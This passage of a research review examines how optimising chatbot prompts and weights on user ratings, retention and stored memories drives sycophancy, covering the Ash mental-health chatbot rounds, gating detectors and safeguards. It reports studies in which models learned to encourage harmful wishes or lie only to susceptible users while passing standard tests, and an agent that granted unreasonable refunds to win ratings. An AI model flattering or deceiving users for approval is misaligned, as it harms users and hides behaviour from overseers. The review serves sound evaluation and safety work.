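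In these runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy in particular. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users in that setting to as little as 2%. The model was given a short description of each user. The descriptions suggested that these few were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in the 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions did not portray the susceptible users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

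Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change because they contained none of the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. Even when all users had rewarded that behaviour, the trained models often scored no worse than the original on two sycophancy tests and one test for toxic language. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference between the trained and original models' scores.

Two attempted remedies were disappointing. One was to add examples from public safety datasets, which made up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's test scores, so it looked safer than it was.

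The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. It often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to discourage users from travelling instead of lying about bookings, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned from borderline ones that passed.

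These results depend on how the researchers wrote the simulated users. The experiments did not measure how many real people would reward encouragement to take drugs, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their advice setting is unrealistic. But the experiments show that a rare source of bad feedback can be enough to train harmful behaviour if the model can detect that source.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. The Meta experiment confirmed with real users that training on reactions can produce unintended behaviour, though what it found was mostly silly. *Who's in Charge?* found that real users sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that distort their picture of reality. The best delusion prompt in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment also treated trusting and sceptical users differently. But half of their simulated users were trusting, so the experiment does not show whether a prompt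 optimiser would find a group as small as 2%.

### Which parts of this apply to prompts

Tuning prompts on ratings creates the same incentive as training weights on them, because both methods keep what scores well. The final step of the GPT-4o release worked the same way as prompt selection, in that OpenAI gave users a handful of candidates and released the one with the best figures. If the candidates had differed only in their system prompts, the test would have favoured a flattering prompt for the same reason.

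Meta's training made about 10,000 updates, each based on 128 examples, while Zhu and colleagues tested 19 candidate prompts over eight rounds on the mental-health chatbot Ash. Thousands of updates can add up small advantages that a test of two prompts would probably miss. Suppose a new prompt's only effect is to add farewells to another 2% of answers, which would raise the share of answers with a heart from 0.1% to 0.102%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a developer would need about 40 million answers under each prompt to detect that difference reliably.

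But a few steps can still make a large change. Weight training has to make farewells more common gradually, whereas a prompt optimiser can write "end every answer with a warm goodbye" in a single edit. Fewer steps protect against faint patterns in the ratings, but not against strong ones.

Precise targeting is also harder with a prompt. When training updates the weights, each rating adjusts how the model responds to text like the rated conversation, so ratings from the 2% mainly affect answers to similar users. A prompt optimiser that receives only an approval rate gets those users' ratings averaged with everyone else's. If a special rule for them raised their approval from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points. If overall approval started at 70%, detecting that rise would take about 51,000 ratings per prompt.

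An optimiser that processes transcripts, such as GEPA, could detect the group without such a large test. But a batch of 100 conversations would contain only two of these users on average, and the optimiser would have to identify what they had in common. The risk is greater for a large group with an obvious shared feature, such as anxious users who dislike warnings.

A behavior trained into the weights is also hard to remove without losing something else, which is why OpenAI kept the sycophantic March version of GPT-4o. If the behavior comes from a prompt, a developer can usually delete one line and keep the rest.

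OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example of how far a trained habit can spread. OpenAI had trained its models to follow a system prompt for a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that style happened to favour metaphors with goblins and other creatures. Answers under the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and still had the habit, so the company had to add an instruction against it to the prompt of its coding tool.

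This reward was for a style, not for user approval, but it shows that training under one prompt can change a model's behaviour under others. A tuned prompt does not have this effect by itself, because deleting it restores the model's earlier behaviour. But its effects can reach the weights if a developer later trains a model on conversations produced under it. According to OpenAI, the goblins spread partly because some rewarded answers containing the habit became training data, which made the next model more inclined to repeat it. If the tax firm trained its next model on highly rated conversations from its supportive prompt, the flattery could pass into the weights in the same way and remain after someone deleted the line that caused it.

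## Repeated rounds in live use

Each round of tuning starts from the prompt that won the previous round, so a change too small to matter once can recur round after round.

### How small shifts add up

Suppose the tax firm's first prompt leads the model to endorse users' mistakes 10% of the time, and each round's winner raises that rate by 1.5 percentage points. After 12 rounds, the rate is 28%. If the firm compares each winner only with the current prompt, on 500 questions that contain known mistakes, the measured difference has a typical chance error of 2 to 3 points, which can hide a 1.5-point rise. Comparing the twelfth winner with the first prompt would clearly show the 18-point rise.

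Shifts in random directions would mostly cancel out. If each round moved the rate up or down by 1.5 points with equal probability, the typical total change after 12 rounds would be about 5 points (1.5 × √12) in either direction. A rise of 18 points requires every round to move the rate up, which can happen when users prefer agreement. The optimiser must also keep finding rewrites that produce more agreement than the current prompt. The rise ends when it finds no more such rewrites or users tire of the flattery.

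A decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that kept records of its past actions and their ratings, and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. The share of unsafe answers was stable until it jumped at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure the size of the jump, but the logs show that one misleading rating can cause one.

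### A yardstick that moves

An A/B test normally compares a new prompt with the current one. Nie and colleagues tested Meta's character chatbot this way, typically giving each version 10% of traffic and measuring the results over a week. A series of such tests never directly compares the twelfth version with the first. A gate has the same weakness if it allows a small decline relative to the current prompt. If the tax firm tolerated a rise of 2 points per round in endorsed mistakes, all 12 winners in the example would pass.

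A fixed test set avoids this problem. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a data-analysis assistant that went through 30 versions of its prompts and skills, all scored on the same test set. The score rose from 78.2 for the first version to a peak of 89.5 for version 19, and the last version scored 89.0. A developer who compared each version only with the one before could easily have missed that the last 11 brought no net gain. Most of the score depended on criteria such as factual correctness and faithfulness to the evidence, so a pleasing but wrong answer would lose points. However, a fixed set can go out of date, and prompts can overfit to it if developers also use it to choose which versions to keep.

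### Users who leave

The users who give ratings also change. Suppose 60 of every 100 users of the tax assistant want reassurance and 40 want candour, and both groups approve 70% of answers under the old prompt. Under a more supportive prompt, the first group approves 80% and the second 50%. The overall approval rate is then 68%, so the old prompt should win. But if half of the second group stops using the assistant during the test, the remaining 80 users approve 72.5% of answers, and the supportive prompt wins. If the firm adopts it, three quarters of the users who rate the next round will want reassurance.

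*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop. Its example is a speech recogniser that works poorly for non-native speakers. They stop using it, so new data come only from native speakers, and the developer has little evidence that anything is wrong. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows mathematically that repeated updates can shrink a poorly served group and widen the performance gap between groups. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same process in content recommendation services.

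A metric that counts everyone originally assigned to a prompt, including those who leave, is less vulnerable. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that averages over active users can miss the total effect of a change. Even a better metric has to be measured over a long enough period. In a test described in *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019), adding display ads to a search page raised revenue per user by 2.2% after 14 days. After 90 days, revenue was 2.0% lower than without the ads, because dissatisfied users had left.

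Users who leave may take their ratings to a rival chatbot. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback, with 90% of each model's feedback coming from one party's supporters. The paired models gave different answers to 12 to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. In a simulation of repeated rounds, the models attracted different audiences, learned from them and diverged further. Pooling the feedback from both audiences cut disagreement between the paired versions of one small model from 31.9% to 3.8%. The researchers trained weights rather than prompts and made the feedback deliberately lopsided, so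 their results demonstrate the mechanism but not how strong it is in real use.

### Eight rounds on a mental-health chatbot

Zhu and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of eight rounds of prompt tuning on live users of the mental-health chatbot Ash. In each round, they chose the winning prompt by next-day retention from the candidates that had passed safety and sycophancy checks. Clinical experts reviewed the candidates but never edited one. Generating the candidates took about an hour and cost $66 on average, so the 48-hour tests were the main limit on how fast the rounds could run.

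The table shows the winner of each round. The corrected gain uses the shrinkage method described earlier to adjust for the winner's curse. The last column gives the estimated probability, without that correction, that the winner was better than the current prompt.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Measured gain | Corrected gain | Probability of being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First optimised prompt | 5.91% | 1.63% | 88% |
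| 2 | Pacing of emotional depth in first sessions | 2.45% | 1.48% | 82% |
| 3 | None (current prompt kept) | – | 0 | – |
| 4 | Depth pacing and a ban on jargon | 1.52% | 1.10% | 63% |
| 5 | "Honest over agreeable" | 5.12% | 2.56% | 98% |
| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | 1.77% | 1.30% | 77% |
| 7 | More variety between replies | 3.09% | 1.91% | 92% |
| 8 | "Active identity construction" | 6.53% | 2.53% | 98% |

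Only two rounds were convincing on their own. The measured gains compound to 29.4%, and the corrected gains to 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%. These are relative gains, so a 13.2% gain would raise the share of users returning the next day from 30% under the original prompt to about 34% under the last one. Zhu and colleagues also estimated the bias by simulating the selection of winners, which gave a gain of 11.1%. This suggests that small improvements can accumulate across rounds, as small harms can.

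The figure depends heavily on the estimate that the average candidate raised retention by 1.02%. If that average effect were zero and nothing else changed, the same correction would give a total gain of about 7.6%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the published interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the average as known.

They also kept no lasting control group on the original prompt, because company policy forbids leaving users on a prompt that staff firmly believe is worse. As a result, nobody compared the final prompt directly with the first. The total is accurate only if early gains lasted while later rounds added to them, but the users and the app were changing. Next-day retention across the whole app rose by a similar 13.7% over the period, but Zhu and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because it was not measured in a controlled experiment.

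### What the gates caught

In every round, an automated detector checked the chatbot's messages for safety violations and sycophancy. The results from round 4 show why this mattered.

| Prompt | Sycophantic messages | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 2.72% | 0.018% |
| "Conversational brevity" | 13.78% | 0.010% |
| "Affirm what is" | 2.16% | 0.025% |
| Depth pacing and a ban on jargon (winner) | 2.41% | 0.014% |

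The brevity prompt had an acceptable retention result, but the gate excluded it because its rate of sycophantic messages was five times that of the current prompt. Zhu and colleagues do not report whether it would have won otherwise. The result is still direct evidence from a live service that a prompt can score acceptably on a behavioural metric while making the chatbot much more sycophantic. Some users had already talked to this version, since its retention was measured before the gate excluded it.

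The prompts' names would have misled a reviewer. "Affirm what is" sounds like flattery, while brevity sounds neutral, yet "Affirm what is" had the lowest rate of sycophancy in the round. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the effect of brevity, but short replies may keep the validation and drop the qualifications that would have followed it.

Other results from Ash suggest that tuning on users' behaviour need not lead to flattery. The "honest over agreeable" prompt was one of the two convincing winners. Sycophancy under the promoted prompts stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7% of messages over the eight rounds, and safety violations never exceeded 0.04%. These are absolute rates rather than comparisons with the previous prompt, so they would have shown a slow rise in anything the detector can recognise.

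However, every promoted prompt had passed the sycophancy gate, so the stable rates do not show what would have happened if the team had selected on retention alone. The rates also cover all messages, including many that gave the chatbot no occasion to flatter. If one message in ten offered such an occasion, an overall rate of 2.4% would mean that the chatbot was sycophantic in 24% of those cases. The team also selected on retention rather than thumbs-up ratings, so the results do not show what effect selecting on those ratings would have had.

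The gates may also miss changes that are neither unsafe nor plainly sycophantic. Under the final prompt, Ash should not take a conversation to a deeper emotional level than the user has, or suggest what lies "underneath" a complaint. For example, if a user is frustrated that her dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should help with the dog rather than suggest that she is upset about losing control of her life. This is a sensible correction for a chatbot that over-interprets, but therapy sometimes requires raising what a person avoids. A prompt that makes Ash do this less often could improve retention without triggering either gate.

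### Does coming back mean getting better?

Retention data is easier to collect than questionnaires. Zhu and colleagues also favour it because people who use Ash more tend to show greater improvement in depression, and because longer-term benefit can be measured only if enough users return.

*Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for all three. Only 298 of the Ash users in the sample completed the depression questionnaire at both the start and three weeks later, and 52.2% of all users dropped out early. In a larger group of 23,813, depression fell by 0.54 standard deviations among the heaviest users and by 0.13 among early dropouts. But the larger group's depression scores were a model's predictions, and Wolfe and colleagues caution against treating the number of sessions as a primary measure of engagement.

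Other studies of Ash show a weaker and less consistent link. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users with symptoms of depression or anxiety. Overall, each additional active day in a two-week period was associated with a drop of 0.15 points on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. Among the 147 people classed as non-responders, each additional day was associated with a rise of 0.22 points. Frequent use can therefore accompany worsening symptoms, but this does not show that Ash made these people worse. People may use it more in bad weeks, and the researchers had formed the groups partly by how depression scores changed.

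Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, studied 1,284 people who answered surveys when they joined and four weeks later. On average, their sleep, relationships and life satisfaction improved slightly. Inflated self-image, which some fear sycophantic chatbots cause, did not increase. Ten more active days were associated with life satisfaction 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for people's starting scores, no measure of use explained more than 1.2% of the remaining differences in daily functioning.

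Slingshot employees co-wrote all three studies, and the studies by Hull and colleagues and by Van Swearingen and colleagues had no control group. Van Swearingen and colleagues point out that people may leave because they feel especially bad or because they feel well and no longer need help. Both count as failures when success is measured by retention. Bauta, a researcher at New York University, makes a similar criticism of digital mental-health tools in general, noting that engagement alone does not consistently reduce distress.

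Even a strong correlation would not show that a prompt edit that brings people back also helps them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. It gives the example of a company that finds that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, then sends a notification every 7 days. This raises 7-day activity, which may then no longer predict 60-day activity.

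However, the workshop's participants also agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. When Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

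Sycophancy, like clickbait, may please people at once and harm them later. If so, a test of next-day retention is too short to detect the harm. Retention on Ash is therefore a reasonable measure of whether people give the chatbot a chance, but weak evidence that they benefit. Zhu and colleagues accept that changes in symptoms matter more, but say these appear too slowly to be measured in each prompt test.

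### Other systems that learn from feedback

Other live systems run similar loops with less human judgement. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to a recommendation service, collects the A/B results, and stores them in its memory to guide its next proposal. Human experts can block risks to the system, but they do not judge whether a change is beneficial. If the chosen metric rewards something undesirable, they have no role in correcting it.

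*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a better test of lasting effects. Its system stores what users say about their recommendations and adjusts what they see. The live test ran for several months, long enough for the novelty to wear off and the system's oldest records to expire. Negative feedback fell markedly.

Personal assistants that write notes about their users have the fastest feedback loops, because they can change their own instructions after any conversation without an A/B test. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two such assistants, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In one case, a user insisted that throwing away belongings is never right, and the assistant saved a note that the user preferred a keep-everything method. In a new conversation, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, and the assistant wrote one that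 instructed the client to catalogue every item.

When an assistant had saved a user's claim in a note, its later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. This may be partly because an assistant that readily accepts a claim is more likely both to save it and to repeat it. But when Mao and colleagues firmly instructed one model not to save such claims, the rate returned to the level of runs without a note, so the notes themselves probably matter. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled preference.

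Newer models failed less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol, though a saved note still more than doubled the rate for newer models as a group. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) also found that stored memories increase sycophancy, raising the average failure rate from 19.3% to between roughly 37.5% and 44.9%.

Memory can also preserve corrections. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared conversations in which an assistant had supported a user's mistake with conversations in which it had pushed back. With one memory system, pushing back lowered later sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7% on moral questions and from 8.5% to 3.6% on science questions. When users had also admitted their mistake, sycophancy fell sharply with every memory system tested.

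## Whose ratings shape the prompt

The developer ends up with one system prompt for all users, however many rounds of tuning they run, and chooses it using ratings from the few users who gave any. If those few want something different from everyone else, the prompt will suit the raters.

### Who rates

Users rarely rate responses. In 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant, *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations.

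People who rate are unlikely to be typical. Rating takes effort, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) notes that in recommendation services this biases feedback towards more expressive users. Some people rate far more often than others. In data on video recommendations from *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), 60% of users reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, while about 4% reported at least one in 100. Per video seen, each of these frequent reporters had at least ten times the influence of someone in the 60%. The gap may be smaller for chatbots, where clicking thumbs-down usually takes fewer steps than reporting a video.

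People who use a chatbot more have more answers to rate, which widens the differences in how much each person's ratings count. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent between 14 and 277 messages each. If all of them had rated the same share of answers, the heaviest user would have counted about 20 times as much as the lightest. The study admitted only regular chatbot users, so the range on a public service is probably wider.

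Use also varies with age and education. The survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that age was the most consistent predictor of what regular users did with chatbots. Each additional ten years of age was associated with 18% lower odds of using one for planning and collaboration, so a 65-year-old's odds would be less than half of a 25-year-old's. A university degree was associated with 45% higher odds.

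### A prompt that wins on ratings and loses on users

Suppose 800 of the tax firm's 1,000 users are employees with simple questions, and the other 200 are self-employed people who use the assistant all the time. A new prompt tells the model to skip basic explanations. The self-employed users like the shorter answers, but many employees can no longer follow them.

| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
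| Users | 800 | 200 |
| Questions per user each month | 2 | 20 |
| Share of answers rated | 1% | 5% |
| Ratings each month | 16 | 200 |
| Approval under the old prompt | 70% | 70% |
| Approval under the new prompt | 50% | 76% |

The measured approval rate rises from 70% to 74%, so the new prompt wins. If the firm weighted all answers equally, including unrated ones, the new prompt would score 68.6% and narrowly lose. If it weighted all users equally, the new prompt would score 55.2% and lose badly.

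A group's weight in the approval rate is its share of all ratings:

weight = (users × questions per user × share rated) / total ratings

The self-employed are 20% of the users but have 93% of the weight. A one-point rise in their approval offsets a 12.5-point drop among employees. Even if the employees had disapproved of every answer, the new prompt would have scored 70.4% and won. This assumes the new prompt doesn't change how often people rate. If annoyed employees rated more often, their weight would rise.

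Giving every user equal weight corrects for unequal rating rates, but it also gives 80% of the weight to the employees' approval rate, which is based on only 16 ratings and has a typical error of about 12 points. The average can also rise while approval falls in the smaller group. If another prompt raised approval among employees from 70% to 74% and lowered it among the self-employed, who are a fifth of users, from 70% to 58%, the average over users would still rise from 70% to 70.8%.

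A conditional rule might serve both groups, for example by explaining terms only to users who seem unfamiliar with them. But an optimiser that receives only an approval rate cannot detect the two groups.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated a conflict of this kind. They created 60 artificial raters, split equally between those who preferred short, detailed and technical answers, and trained a single reward model on all their choices. The model matched one group's choices 56% of the time and the other two groups' 40 to 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Separate reward models for raters with similar tastes matched their groups' choices 64 to 73% of the time. The paper calls the best-served group the majority, although each group had 20 raters. The simulation is therefore better evidence that one model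 cannot satisfy conflicting tastes than that a single model favours the larger group.

Some methods of training model weights try to protect the worst-served group instead of raising the average. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), a widely used method of this type approaches parity only when the minority makes up about 20% of the data. A group whose members rarely submit ratings may never reach that share, even if it has many users.

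### How much tastes differ

The largest comparison of groups is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The researchers, who work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, and picked the better one. The researchers recruited separately from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and used a statistical model to separate the effects of these overlapping traits.

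Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. If younger people give most of a service's ratings, its prompt is likely to drift towards what they prefer.

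These figures compare whole models, and two versions of a prompt usually differ less than two models do. The study also shows that an overall vote can leave out trust, since most people could name a favourite without seeing any difference in how trustworthy the two models were. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of cases when asked which model was better overall, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety.

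Some groups of raters also reward agreement more than others. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a net preference for the more agreeable answer of 19.6 points among Chatbot Arena visitors, 14.7 among HH-RLHF crowdworkers and 3.3 among Community Alignment annotators. They suggest that the difference comes partly from the role each project gave people. A visitor to a public site may choose what they personally like, while an annotator in a study of values may judge more deliberately. Expertise may matter too, judging by OpenAI's comparison of ordinary users' and experts' choices.

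Evidence on culture and language is thinner, partly because of who took part in the studies. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from many countries and linked every rating to a profile of the rater. *PLURAL* (2026) argues that PRISM still leans heavily towards Western countries and lacks diversity of values. *PLURAL* also reports better results than Community Alignment for India, with about a third as many training examples, and for Brazil, with just over half as many. These results come from training model weights rather than tuning prompts, but they suggest that a developer cannot make up for the wrong raters or questions by collecting more data.

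Raters also can't show that their values differ unless the answers they compare differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, found that models tend to give very similar answers to the same question. The project therefore generated deliberately varied sets of answers, and it collected 66% of its comparisons in languages other than English. A prompt optimiser can have the same problem. If one language model writes all the candidate prompts and those prompts produce similar answers, an even vote does not show that users want the same thing.

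### One-sided feedback and one-sided answers

The clearest evidence that optimising on one group's ratings can spread its views comes from training model weights. Törnberg and colleagues trained paired models on artificial feedback that was mostly Democratic or mostly Republican. To test whether the effect was limited to the subjects the feedback covered, they also removed one area, such as economic policy, from the training questions and then tested the models on it. The two copies of a small Qwen model still gave different answers to 34 to 40% of the questions, depending on the format, and kept at least about two thirds of their partisan gap. The other two model families were less consistent. Mistral's partisan gap carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare.

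More feedback made the models diverge further. In a test with an even smaller model, Törnberg and colleagues raised the number of simulated raters per question from 10 to 50 without changing the questions or the political mix. The two copies then disagreed on 32.9% of new questions, up from 20.6%. This was a single run, but it is what one would expect if the audience causes systematic error.

None of these experiments tuned a prompt, and their results depended heavily on the strength of the training. With gentler training, the copies disagreed on only 3 to 4% of new questions. A lopsided audience may well affect a prompt less than it affects weights. A reviewer would also notice an instruction to favour one party, but might not notice a preference for one side's vocabulary or choice of examples.

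In another experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained each model on balanced feedback that stated the user's party. Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19 to 24% of questions, while Qwen did so on 3 to 4%. A service can avoid siding with one group by telling each group what it prefers to hear.

### Personal prompts and memories

Many chatbots now add text about the individual user to the system prompt, such as the user's own instructions or notes from past conversations. Unlike a shared prompt, this text affects only that user's answers, so users can get what they prefer without being in the majority. Someone who is vegan can get vegan recipes without imposing them on everyone else, and the tax firm's employees can keep their explanations while the self-employed get short answers.

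It is risky for the chatbot to store a user's beliefs in the same place as instructions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once said his school taught him that the Great Wall is visible from space. When he later asks a neutral question about it, the model may treat his old remark as evidence. The researchers tested three models on factual questions, with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer. With the remark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that matched the remark rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

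*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed invented memories in the system prompt, where commercial chatbots commonly put memories, and asked 18 models questions that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate for sycophancy was about 97%. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that provoked failures, and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was sycophantic. The differences between models are more informative, with GPT-5.2 failing in 59% of cases and three models failing in all of them.

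Jain and colleagues condensed two weeks of each student's real chats into a memory profile, then asked five models for advice on personal disputes with and without the profile. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. The study covered 38 students from American colleges, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users, but the results show that the effect does not depend on invented people or on questions chosen to cause trouble.

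In the profile experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other person made little difference, so the models seem to respond to how well the profile fits the message. The average rise fell from 7 points to 2.4 when a long conversation about science and coding separated the profile from the message.

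Stored information can also limit the advice people get. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, combined 50 invented people with 100 open questions and listed the options that would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options when it had no profile of the person and 34% when it had one. The options that it and the other models left out varied with the person's gender, age and physical health, in ways that Wang and colleagues say amplify social stereotypes. Some of the drop may be harmless, since a good adviser might recommend only the three best options, but that would not explain why women and men with the same needs should hear about different ones.

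Wang and colleagues also reversed the preferences in the profiles, so that a user who had favoured A now favoured B. The answer switched sides in 94.8% of cases, so the slant was caused by the stored preference rather than by a bias already in the model.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested several biographical details and found that a stated political ideology shifted the answers most in every model. Answers can also shift when users haven't stated their politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT invented users through its memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers followed the politics that ChatGPT could infer. In the study by Jain and colleagues, political explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

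Withholding memories can reduce sycophancy, but it also withholds helpful information. In *PersistBench*, a filter that passed on only memories closely resembling the question cut the sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. The researchers had more success with GEPA, the optimiser that reads transcripts. They gave it 20 examples each of sycophancy, irrelevant use of memories and helpful use, together with a judge's reasoning, and it produced instructions to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as fact. No other prompt they tried did better on sycophancy without making less use of helpful memories. GEPA can therefore reduce sycophancy if the score it receives counts sycophancy as a failure.

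### Dishonest ratings

A few people can also steer a system by rating dishonestly, especially where honest ratings are scarce. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could change the behaviour of a model whose weights were trained on user feedback. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt optimisers were much more sensitive to corrupted scores than to harmful requests among the examples.

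### The case for listening to users

The alternatives to user ratings also give some people more say than others. A developer who relies on paid annotators decides whom to hire and usually tells them what a good answer looks like. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* gave its participants no such guidelines, so that their ratings would show what people from different backgrounds value. Petrova and colleagues add that benchmarks measure a model's knowledge but not how it treats users.

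Ratings also let users report needs that no one on the developer's staff has. An annotation team without Hindi speakers, for example, would not have noticed that Meta's chatbot answered Hindi messages in English. If few users share a need, however, an average over all users may hide their complaints.

Users can also show dissatisfaction without rating an answer. In the 40,000 sessions with 65 dislikes, *UXBench* found 10,337 cases in which users repeated a request and 4,773 in which they rephrased one. These signals are harder to interpret, since people sometimes repeat a request just to get another version, but they come from a much wider group than the habitual raters. The tax firm's 800 employees leave 16 ratings a month. An employee baffled by a curt answer may never click thumbs-down, but she will probably ask again.

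## Safeguards and how well they work

A developer who wants to keep using ratings can start by asking users more than one question.

### Asking about accuracy and liking separately

A thumbs-up combines several judgements that a short questionnaire can separate. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters used six statements to score answers given to people seeking advice. The statements covered clarity, effectiveness, personalisation, tone, over-pleasing and whether the raters would use the adviser again. The raters also ranked the answers, in one case while imagining that the person followed the advice for several months.

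Asking users to rate different qualities separately helps only if they can tell those qualities apart. Participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues distinguished feeling supported from learning something, but those in the study by Cheng and colleagues gave the chatbot that agreed with them higher marks for quality, competence and integrity. The tax firm should therefore ask about things its users know, such as whether the answer covered the right tax year.

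If users produce something with the chatbot's help, a developer can grade what they produce instead. For example, in a study from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants received feedback on their writing from a chatbot with one of four system prompts, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. The researchers examined the participants' revisions and the quality of the final text.

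### Asking again once the outcome is known

People who rate advice immediately must guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that tuning on such ratings favours answers that make people too optimistic. Its method collects ratings after the outcome instead. Because real outcomes are slow and can be harmful, a language model simulates what happens after the user's decision. The simulation does not use the chatbot's claims about the outcome, so false claims cannot improve its rating.

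Researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model as shopping assistants, one on immediate ratings and one on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people each used one version to choose a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see which products had the feature. Participants rated their satisfaction, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated their satisfaction again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

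| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. An A/B test of immediate satisfaction would have shown almost no difference between the two chatbots, although one left people worse off on average.

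This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the study trained model weights rather than prompts, used a language model to supply the training ratings, and chose a task with a quick, clear outcome. Even then, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, and the same gap exists in tax advice, where a user wrongly told that she cannot deduct something may never find out. Later ratings will therefore penalise overly permissive advice more than overly cautious advice.

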